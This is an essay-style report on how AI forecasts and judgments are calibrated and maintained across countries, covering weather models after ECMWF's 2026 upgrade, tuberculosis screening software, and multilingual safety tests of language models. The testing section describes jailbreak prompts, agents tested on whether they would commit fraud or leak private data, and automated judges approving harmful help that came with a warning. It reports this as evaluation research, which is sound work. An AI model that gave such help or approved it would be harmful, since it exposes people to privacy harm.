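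Testers must also specify which kind of confidence they are measuring. A user usually sees phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", not the probabilities inside the model. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that these two kinds of confidence persistently differ, and that models did worse in other languages than in English. A ministry planning to give farmers a chatbot should therefore check the confidence farmers will see, just as a weather service should score the forecast it publishes.

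### Automated judges and human raters

Most chatbot answers can't be checked against a known correct answer. Developers often use another language model to grade them, because human raters are slow and expensive. The grades then serve as ground truth, as satellite products do where there are no gauges. These grades can be least reliable where human raters are hardest to find.

An international network of government AI safety institutes tested such judges in two joint exercises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier one, in which two open models answered prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language rated the same answers.

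The judge disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four languages, including Swahili, the figure was 5% or less. A lack of training data therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Japanese has far more text online than Swahili. The languages are not fully comparable, though, because the Cantonese test left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

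The judge's most common mistake was to approve answers that gave harmful help after a warning. One user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal issues but explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human rater thought the answer encouraged the user. The raters for Cantonese also found that the judge ignored the regional context.

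The later exercise tested agents, models that can use tools such as email. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Two judges disagreed with the human raters much more often than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

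Agents' actions are harder to judge than chatbot answers, which probably explains much of the increase. The organisers also changed the procedure after feedback from the earlier exercise, keeping the judges' verdicts separate from the raters' forms to avoid influencing the raters. Some of the agreement in the earlier exercise may therefore have come from raters following the judge.

*IndicSafe* (2026) gives a more favourable result for South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 verdicts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64:

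kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' guidelines mirrored the judge's instructions. This probably raised the agreement, but also meant the people and the model were applying the same standard.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Sometimes a judge and a rater disagree and neither is wrong, because nobody has settled what the right answer is. In the agent tests, it was unclear whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for such tasks before the test starts. Without that agreement, a judge's stated probability that an answer is acceptable cannot be well or badly calibrated, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

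Evaluators can usually check answers about law and established practice once they specify a place and a date. The rules on evicting a tenant without notice may differ between Kenya and France, but lawyers in each country could write an answer key. For medical advice, the key could come from national treatment guidelines. Cantonese speakers live under several legal systems, so the Canadian team that prepared the Cantonese test used the norms of Hong Kong.

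Questions of value are harder, because informed people in the same place can disagree. Suppose six of ten raters in one country find an answer acceptable. One judge gives a 60% chance that it is acceptable, and another gives 95%. Their Brier scores depend on what counts as the outcome.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Judge says 60% | Judge says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome is the majority's verdict | 0.16 | 0.00 |
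| Outcome is each rater's own verdict | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The second judge does better if the majority decides, and the first does better if every rater counts. Either standard can be reasonable. A company that must allow or block an answer may need a single verdict, while a government that wants to know how divided its citizens are should count every rater.

Both standards also depend on who the raters are. Most languages in the multilingual test had only a few raters, and three lawyers in Nairobi might judge an answer differently from three farmers near Lake Turkana. Even with a large random sample of raters, good calibration would show only that the judge is good at predicting people's opinions, which may be wrong.

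Weather forecasting has a mild version of this problem. Researchers had to define the start of the monsoon before they could score forecasts of it, and a different definition changed the results. Once they had chosen a definition, they could check the forecasts against rain gauge readings, whereas for questions of value the measurement depends on people too.

### Which practices carry over

Comparing a model with a simple local baseline works well outside meteorology, and it makes the results for automated judges look worse. Human raters passed about 35% of the agents' attempts overall, so a judge that failed every attempt would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. The two real judges disagreed with them about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute. That is only about a third and a fifth less often than the baseline. Their worst rates, 36%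 and 41%, may be no better than failing everything. In the earlier exercise, a judge that accepted every answer would have disagreed with the raters about 21% of the time, hardly more often than the real judge did in Japanese. These comparisons are rough because each language needs its own baseline, but an evaluator can calculate one from the raters' verdicts alone.

Repairing a model before judging it also applies to medical AI and language models. The new version of INSIGHT CXR looked much worse than its predecessor at its old threshold, but about equal after the threshold was reset. Zhou and colleagues found that in most languages other than English, the layers shortly before a language model's last layer gave better-calibrated confidence than the last layer. Averaging the better layers for each language improved calibration, and adjusting the temperature improved it further. But choosing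 the layers and the temperature takes questions with known answers in that language, so this repair needs local data, as it does for rain. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration examples in several languages only partly reduced the errors outside English.

A few human ratings can correct an automated judge, just as a few gauges can correct a satellite estimate. The ratings should be a random sample from each language, since a correction based on Mandarin ratings, where the agents' judges were too strict, would increase the error in a language where they were too lenient. Where people disagree about values, the evaluator has to choose the standard first, because it can't be determined by statistical correction.

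Medical AI and language models need continuous checking as much as weather models do, but someone has to collect the outcomes. WHO advises TB programmes to keep monitoring the software after they set the threshold. Programmes can track the share of people it flags at no extra cost, and this can reveal a sudden change, such as a software update, within days. It cannot reveal missed cases, so programmes also need sputum tests from some people with low scores. For a language model, an institute could keep a private set of locally written questions and rerun it on each new version. It would need to update the expected answers when laws or guidelines change.

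This requires the means to run the tests as well as people who speak the language. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the network's three published joint exercises. Kenya, the network's only African member, went from rating answers to designing tasks, but they found no record of it running the models. They note that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own. If it cannot, it will have to wait for another country to repeat the tests each time a developer releases a new model.

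## Who should recalibrate, and how often

An AI weather model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the analysis it starts from can change. An analysis is an estimate of the current weather worldwide, and the centres that produce analyses keep changing their methods. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physical model behind both its forecasts and its analysis. Before the upgrade, ECMWF tested how it would affect AI models that start from that analysis.

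### Five models and a new starting point

In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) started five AI models from the new analysis for dates between 21 January and 20 March 2026. They scored upper-air forecasts against that analysis and near-surface forecasts against station reports, then compared the errors with those the same models made when started from the old analysis.

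The upgrade made ECMWF's physical model more accurate. GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS (version 1.1) lost accuracy, while Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed.

The three models that got worse had all gone through an extra stage of training called fine-tuning. AI weather models usually learn first from about 40 years of ERA5, which ECMWF produces with a 2016 version of the IFS. Daily forecasts start from a newer analysis with different recurring errors, so developers fine-tune some models on several years of recent analyses. Fine-tuning improves the forecasts, but the model also learns the peculiarities of those analyses and loses part of the benefit when ECMWF changes them. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were not fine-tuned. The old operational analysis already differed from their training data, so another change probably affected them less. A fine-tuned model can still be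 more accurate than these two after losing some of its accuracy.

The published averages cover the northern hemisphere and can hide larger local changes. GraphCast's average bias barely changed, but its six-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors there grew. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that a change in the treatment of sea ice may be the cause. A similar shift over Chad could easily go unnoticed because the country has few stations that could detect it.

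ECMWF could repair its own model, AIFS, because it had five months of early data from the new system. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. A final round of training on the new data alone worked poorly because the model either fitted the quirks of those five months or failed to learn the new analysis, depending on how strongly each example adjusted it. Mixing the new data with older data worked better. AIFS version 2 did better than version 1.1 when started from the new analysis.

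The repair was incomplete, however. Version 2's errors in near-surface temperature were about 30% larger in parts of the Arctic than those of the old model on the old analysis, and it also did worse in the tropics. The losses were less evident when Chantry and colleagues measured errors against observations. They considered the new version the right step forward, and expect the next one to improve with more data from the new system, covering more of the year.

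ECMWF stopped running the four outside models because they had lost accuracy, because Aurora and Pangu-Weather do not forecast rain, and because weather services in Germany, Canada and the United States now run newer AI models of their own. Anyone can still run the old models from ECMWF's open data, but a country that relies on one of them has nobody to retrain it before the next upgrade. In the East African comparison, recalibrated GraphCast did well over South Sudan. If South Sudan's weather service had adopted it for that reason, it would now be applying a correction from before the upgrade to forecasts that have changed, even though its copy of the model is the same.

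### How an upgrade spoils a correction

ECMWF's test measured the size of errors, not calibration, but a small shift in a model can make its probabilities badly wrong. Suppose a service has corrected a model so that its temperature forecasts are right on average, with a typical error of 2°C. When the corrected forecast is 37°C, the chance that the temperature exceeds 38°C is about 31%. An upgrade then makes the model 1°C colder, and the service keeps its old correction. On days with a forecast of 37°C, the temperature now averages 38°C, so it exceeds 38°C half the time. The typical error has grown only from 2°C to 2.2°C, an increase that could easily go unnoticed in a monthly summary of average errors.

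A service that updates its correction every day from recent readings will eventually adapt to a new model version. Using a longer record makes the correction less noisy, but data from the old version takes longer to drop out. The table shows the state of the correction ten days after this upgrade, assuming that each day's error is independent.

| Data behind the correction | Random error | Error left over from the upgrade |
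|---|---|---|
| Last 20 days | 0.45°C | 0.5°C |
| Last 100 days | 0.20°C | 0.9°C |
| Only the 10 days since the upgrade | 0.63°C | 0 |
| 100 days before the upgrade, adjusted with a four-week overlap | 0.22°C | 0 |

During the overlap in the last row, both versions forecast the same days. If the new version averages 1°C colder than the old one, the service adds 1°C to its correction. (The table assumes that the difference between the versions varies by about 0.5°C from day to day.) This adjustment needs no new thermometer readings, so it is especially useful where outcomes are scarce. It works for a steady shift, but if the new version also ranks the rainy days differently, the service needs new outcomes.

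ECMWF (2026) provided such an overlap by releasing representative test data for the new IFS and the new AIFS from 14 April, four weeks before it launched both on 12 May. It also announced the launch date in advance and held webinars. This is good practice, but in the Sahel those four weeks come before the monsoon. A service in Chad could have used the test data to adjust its temperature forecasts but would have learned almost nothing about how to adjust its rain forecasts.

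Rerunning the new version over a past rainy season would fill this gap, and AI models can do this quickly. Mtilatila and Skålin report in *AI for EW4All in Malawi* that the AI model Malawi is testing produces a ten-day forecast in 19 minutes on a desktop computer. At that speed, one forecast a day for a 120-day season would take 38 hours. The rerun is enough when only the AI model changes, but if the analysis changes, a centre such as ECMWF would first have to recompute it for the earlier season, which takes a supercomputer.

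### Checking every day and refitting after a change

Weather services do not always know when something has changed, so Nath and colleagues argue that the services should verify forecasts continuously, as they issue them, and report the results to developers. In their view, verification should be a permanent part of quality control instead of an occasional academic study.

Another reason for checking in real time is that developers keep adding recent years to their training data, which leaves fewer past years for a fair test. ECMWF fine-tuned the new AIFS ensemble on data up to 2024, so at launch only 2025 and the first months of 2026 were left for testing. Nath and colleagues want services to flag any overlap between the training and test periods. If a service stores a forecast before the outcome is known, that forecast is a fair test whatever data the model was trained on.

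A simple rule can catch a gross failure. A service that issues 30 independent forecasts of a 70% chance of rain should expect about 21 wet days, and it reviews the model if 15 or fewer are wet. A well-calibrated model would fail this check only 1.7% of the time, but the model would fail about 90% of the time if the true frequency of rain after these forecasts had dropped to 40%. A failure should lead to an investigation, not to an automatic change in the correction, because a well-calibrated model has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of 12 such checks.

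Smaller shifts take longer to detect. In the temperature example, the service would need about 42 independent days to have a 90% chance of detecting the 1°C change. With advance notice of the change, it could start adjusting on the first day.

Refitting too often also does harm, because a correction based on only the last seven days of that record would have a random error of about 0.8°C. A sensible routine is probably to score forecasts every day, refit after each rainy season, and review the correction whenever the model, the analysis, the gauges or the satellite product changes. Someone has to do this work for as long as the model is in use.

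### The developer, the user or a public body

There is a good case for having the developer recalibrate the model, because only the developer can repair the model itself. It knows the training data, controls the versions and can fix a fault once for every user. ECMWF found the problem with AIFS before the launch, which no weather service in Africa could have done alone. But a developer has to balance gains in one region against losses in another. It can use a global average to justify an upgrade that makes forecasts worse in a particular country, and it may lack the local outcome data to detect the decline. A company can also abandon a model when it has a better one to sell.

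Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, often hold the missing outcome data. A port knows when wind stopped its cranes, and a clinic knows how many patients its laboratory can test. Deployers also know what harm errors cause. The tuberculosis programme in Manila adjusted its threshold within two weeks, much faster than any foreign developer would have. The case for letting deployers recalibrate is strongest when they also suffer from the errors, as a port does. It is weaker for a weather app, whose owner may lose a few users when an error leads a farmer to lose a crop. If every app corrected the forecast differently, people could also see different probabilities for the same flood.

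Andrew Tupper, the WMO's chief of early warning services, warns in PINA's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026) that communities may receive conflicting advice from apps, social media and official services, and that AI can be confidently wrong when its data is poor. A national weather service can offer one official probability. It usually has the longest records, a legal duty to warn the public and a minister who must answer for its failures. India's weather service, for example, had the gauge records that made it possible to correct the monsoon forecasts.

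Many weather services lack the means to recalibrate, though. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reports that, in a WMO assessment of 62 countries, only half had the basic capacity to monitor extreme weather, and 16% had less than that. A service that can barely observe a storm will struggle to maintain a statistical correction. It may also be reluctant to publish evidence that its own forecasts are wrong.

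Several of these problems become easier to manage if one organisation supplies the outcomes, another fits the correction, and a third tests it on days left out of the fit before approving it. No organisation then approves its own correction, and a poor country can get statistical help without giving up control of its warnings. However, each organisation may assume that another is checking. A shared arrangement is probably best for most countries with few stations, but only if it specifies who does each task and who pays.

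### What the WMO asks of each centre

Meteorologists already share forecasting among three kinds of centre, under rules set out in a WMO manual (2023). World centres run global models, designated centres have regional or specialised roles, and national centres prepare the forecasts and warnings that their countries need.

The manual distinguishes between what centres "shall" do and what they "should" do. World and regional centres shall monitor the accuracy of their forecasts with standard methods. After every significant change, they shall update the public documentation of their systems and their guidance on the strengths and limits of their forecasts. They must also be able to rerun their past forecasts, which would help a service that wanted an overlap. The WMO can reconsider the status of a centre that falls short of the minimum requirements.

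The rules are less strict for centres that receive these forecasts. WMO advises them to verify the forecasts over their own area and send the results to the producer, and advises national centres to archive their countries' observations. These tasks are not compulsory, which is understandable because some services cannot afford them, but this leaves the most useful check for Chad, a local one, optional. A service could also follow all of this advice and still publish overconfident probabilities, because verifying a forecast does not correct it.

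The system consists of centres that WMO members operate, so a technology company that sends forecasts directly to phones has no duties under it unless a member brings the company in. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), members agreed to write a new strategy for the network that includes AI, and approved regulations meant to give national services an authoritative role in warnings under national law. The regulations would help settle who warns the public, but not who keeps the probabilities accurate.

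### Pilots in Malawi

A single forecast can involve several organisations, as it does in Malawi. The country's weather service, the Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services, runs a version of Bris, an AI model from the Norwegian weather service, MET Norway. Bris builds on AIFS, and Malawi runs it with ECMWF's software package, according to ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026). ECMWF also supplies the starting conditions. In the pilot project, WMO handles the money, oversight and technical support.

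The first pilot ran from April to October 2025. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) describes focus groups in which Malawian forecasters could raise concerns about the new tools. The focus groups matter because WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026) assigns the same forecasters to check the AI forecasts, calibrate them and decide how to use them alongside conventional models.

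That division of work is sensible, but the evidence behind it is still limited. Mtilatila, who heads Malawi's service, and Skålin, who heads MET Norway, describe early results as comparable to those of ECMWF's models. They add that forecasts of extremes need to improve. They also list more systematic evaluation and the use of local data as future work, so Malawi has assigned calibration before it has all the data needed to do it.

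Running the model on its own computers gives Malawi more control over updates. If MET Norway released a version that did worse on heavy rain, Malawi could keep the old one. ECMWF says this control strengthens users' sovereignty. However, Malawi cannot refuse a change to ECMWF's analysis, because its model starts every forecast from the latest one. The 2026 test showed that this kind of change alone can make a fine-tuned model less accurate, so Malawi still needs advance notice of changes and local checks.

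### A donated system in Djibouti and Ethiopia

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA), China's weather service, offers countries a warning platform called MAZU. Xinhua's *China's AI-driven MAZU platform boosts Africa's weather forecasting amid climate change* (2026) reports that the CMA donated a version to Djibouti in July 2025, with a module for the country's port, and handed over an upgrade a year later. The new version has a grid spacing of 3 km instead of 9 km, combines AI models with radar and satellites, and issues a new forecast every six hours.

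The upgrade from a 9 km to a 3 km grid should help Djibouti forecast local storms, but each rainfall forecast will cover a smaller area. Suppose 45 mm falls in one 3 km cell and none in the eight cells around it. The old grid would average this to 5 mm across one 9 km cell. If the port stopped work whenever the forecast exceeded 20 mm, the new version would stop work on some days when the old one would not have. Djibouti would need to choose its thresholds again, and a year of results from the old grid would be of limited help in choosing them.

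In a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, the head of Djibouti's weather service praises MAZU's accuracy, but the report gives no error rates. A donor has an interest in good results, so Djibouti needs its own record of forecasts and outcomes. Chinese experts have trained its staff, which should make it easier to keep one.

Chinese scientists trained specialists at Ethiopia's national weather service, who now manage MAZU themselves. The system combines satellite data with readings from local stations, which probably improves the forecasts, but an independent test would need readings from stations that the system doesn't use. The service already uses recalibrated ECMWF forecasts, a rare advantage that means it could score both systems on the same days.

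### Who pays for the stations

Recording outcomes costs far more than software. The AI project in Malawi had a budget of 245,000 Swiss francs for the year to June 2026, according to WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026). SOFF, the UN fund for weather stations, is spending $3.8 million there, more than ten times as much, to repair four surface stations and install the country's first upper-air station in 15 years.

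Stations also need money every year. allAfrica's *Malawi Launches K6.6 Billion Programme to Strengthen Weather Forecasts* reports that the SOFF programme includes long-term support for operations and maintenance. This support matters more for calibration than opening a station, because a record that stops after two years cannot be used to measure the effect of the next upgrade. Progress elsewhere is uneven. NewsNext's *Data gaps hinder AI's disaster forecasting potential* (2026) reports that 65 WMO members met the international requirements for surface stations in the third quarter of 2026, while the number meeting those for upper-air stations had stalled at about 32.

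The New Statesman's *Ghana must improve meteorological infrastructure to utilize AI* (2026) gives the 2025 accounts of the Ghana Meteorological Agency, which has to raise much of its own money.

| | Million cedis |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | 77.42 |
| Revenue the agency raised itself | 50.88 |
| Running costs | 53.32 |
| Investment | 9.84 |
| Operating cash flow | −3.87 |

The agency raised about two-thirds of its revenue itself, and investment made up less than a sixth of its spending. A 2019 law entitles it to 10% of the charges aircraft pay to land in or fly over Ghana, and 5% of airport tax. Michael Kpessa-Whyte, who heads the government body that oversees state enterprises, has called for the government to implement these provisions and warned that Ghana "cannot always depend on the generosity of others" to observe its weather.

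Aviation fees are steadier than donations, but they give a service that depends on them a reason to sell its data instead of sharing it. Outside researchers might then be unable to check its forecasts. A proposed law would also make the agency a regulator and the only official source of severe weather warnings. Kpessa-Whyte supports the bill but notes the potential conflict between providing forecasts and regulating them. If the agency approved its own corrections and licensed its competitors, nobody would be well placed to challenge a bad probability.

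There is a good case for foreign funding of weather stations in Malawi, because their observations improve forecasts elsewhere. ECMWF's *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (2026) reports that, in its simulations, the benefit of new stations spread across the global system. In return, ECMWF has let every national weather service use a set of its forecast data free of charge since June 2026. Companies that earn money from forecasts could reasonably help pay for the stations too.

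Free exchange of data also allows outside checks. According to WMO (2026), its members agreed in late November 2026 to strengthen the standards and oversight for sharing observations. A service still needs to withhold a few stations for testing, because the readings it shares also enter the analyses and satellite products.

### What the law assigns

Medical AI has more binding rules than weather forecasting. The EU AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, which include much medical software but not ordinary weather forecasts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

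Article 10 of the Act comes close to addressing geographic shift. It requires developers to use data that takes account of the geographical setting where the system is intended to be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data from that setting is presumed to meet this requirement. But neither article sets a minimum number of local outcomes or requires calibrated probabilities.

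Article 72 requires the developer to monitor the system's performance after the sale and throughout its life, partly with data that deployers may provide. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious risks, but it does not generally require them to find out whether each prediction came true. If a hospital never tests patients with low scores, the hospital and the developer could both follow their procedures without learning how many cases the software misses.

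The rules on modification could discourage local recalibration. A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Refitting two parameters might not meet this definition, but a hospital's lawyers could still advise against the risk. Developers can largely solve the problem by including local recalibration in the original assessment, with limits on what a hospital may change.

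Since 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, how they will test them, and what risks the changes might create. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can allow different changes at different hospitals. For example, a company could refit its software at each hospital once it had 500 local cases, and release the new version only if it passed a fixed test.

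This gives the manufacturer a clear way to recalibrate but does not require it to. Nor does the approval give the hospital money to collect outcomes or a right to keep the old version. Neither system offers clinics abroad much protection. The EU Act covers systems that are put on the European market or whose output is used there, so it would generally not cover a European company that sold software only to clinics in Chad. An FDA approval gives those clinics no claim on the manufacturer. Unless Chad has its own rules, their protection depends mostly on their contracts.

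### What a handover agreement would need to specify

A government that buys a model or accepts one as a gift can settle many of these questions before the first forecast. The table lists example terms for a weather model.

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| How will users know what changed? | Every forecast carries the version of the model and of the analysis |
| How much notice does the service get? | Three months, with at least four weeks of overlap and a rerun of one rainy season |
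| Who holds the outcomes? | The national weather service, which keeps some stations for testing only |
| Who fits the correction? | A named team, with technical help from the developer |
| Who approves it? | Someone outside that team, using days left out of the fit |
| What starts a review? | 15 or fewer wet days after 30 independent forecasts of a 70% chance of rain |
| What replaces a failed forecast? | The previous version if it still works, otherwise local climatology |
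| Who pays? | The buyer or donor funds the test stations for as long as the model is in use |
| What if the developer stops? | The service keeps the software, the past forecasts and the right to modify them |

An agreement that lets users refuse an update should also ensure that they still have a working model. For software on a clinic's own computer, the developer can promise to support the old version for a year. A weather model depends on an analysis that will change anyway, so the weather service needs a tested replacement as well as a right of refusal. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the agreement has to require the developer to keep both versions running, because users otherwise can't keep the old one.

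The original agreement should include money for testing, because a model that isn't checked against outcomes will gradually become as hard to trust as one that nobody ever validated. A donor may find it easier to announce a new forecasting system than to pay a technician to empty rain gauges for ten years. If the donor cannot afford both, a simpler model with a few well-maintained gauges is likely to be the better choice.

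Small services may not have enough staff to assign correction and approval to different people. A country with three forecasters could ask a neighbouring service, or a regional centre such as ICPAC in Kenya, to test the correction on the withheld stations. The outside tester would send back the scores, and the national service would decide whether to publish the probabilities.
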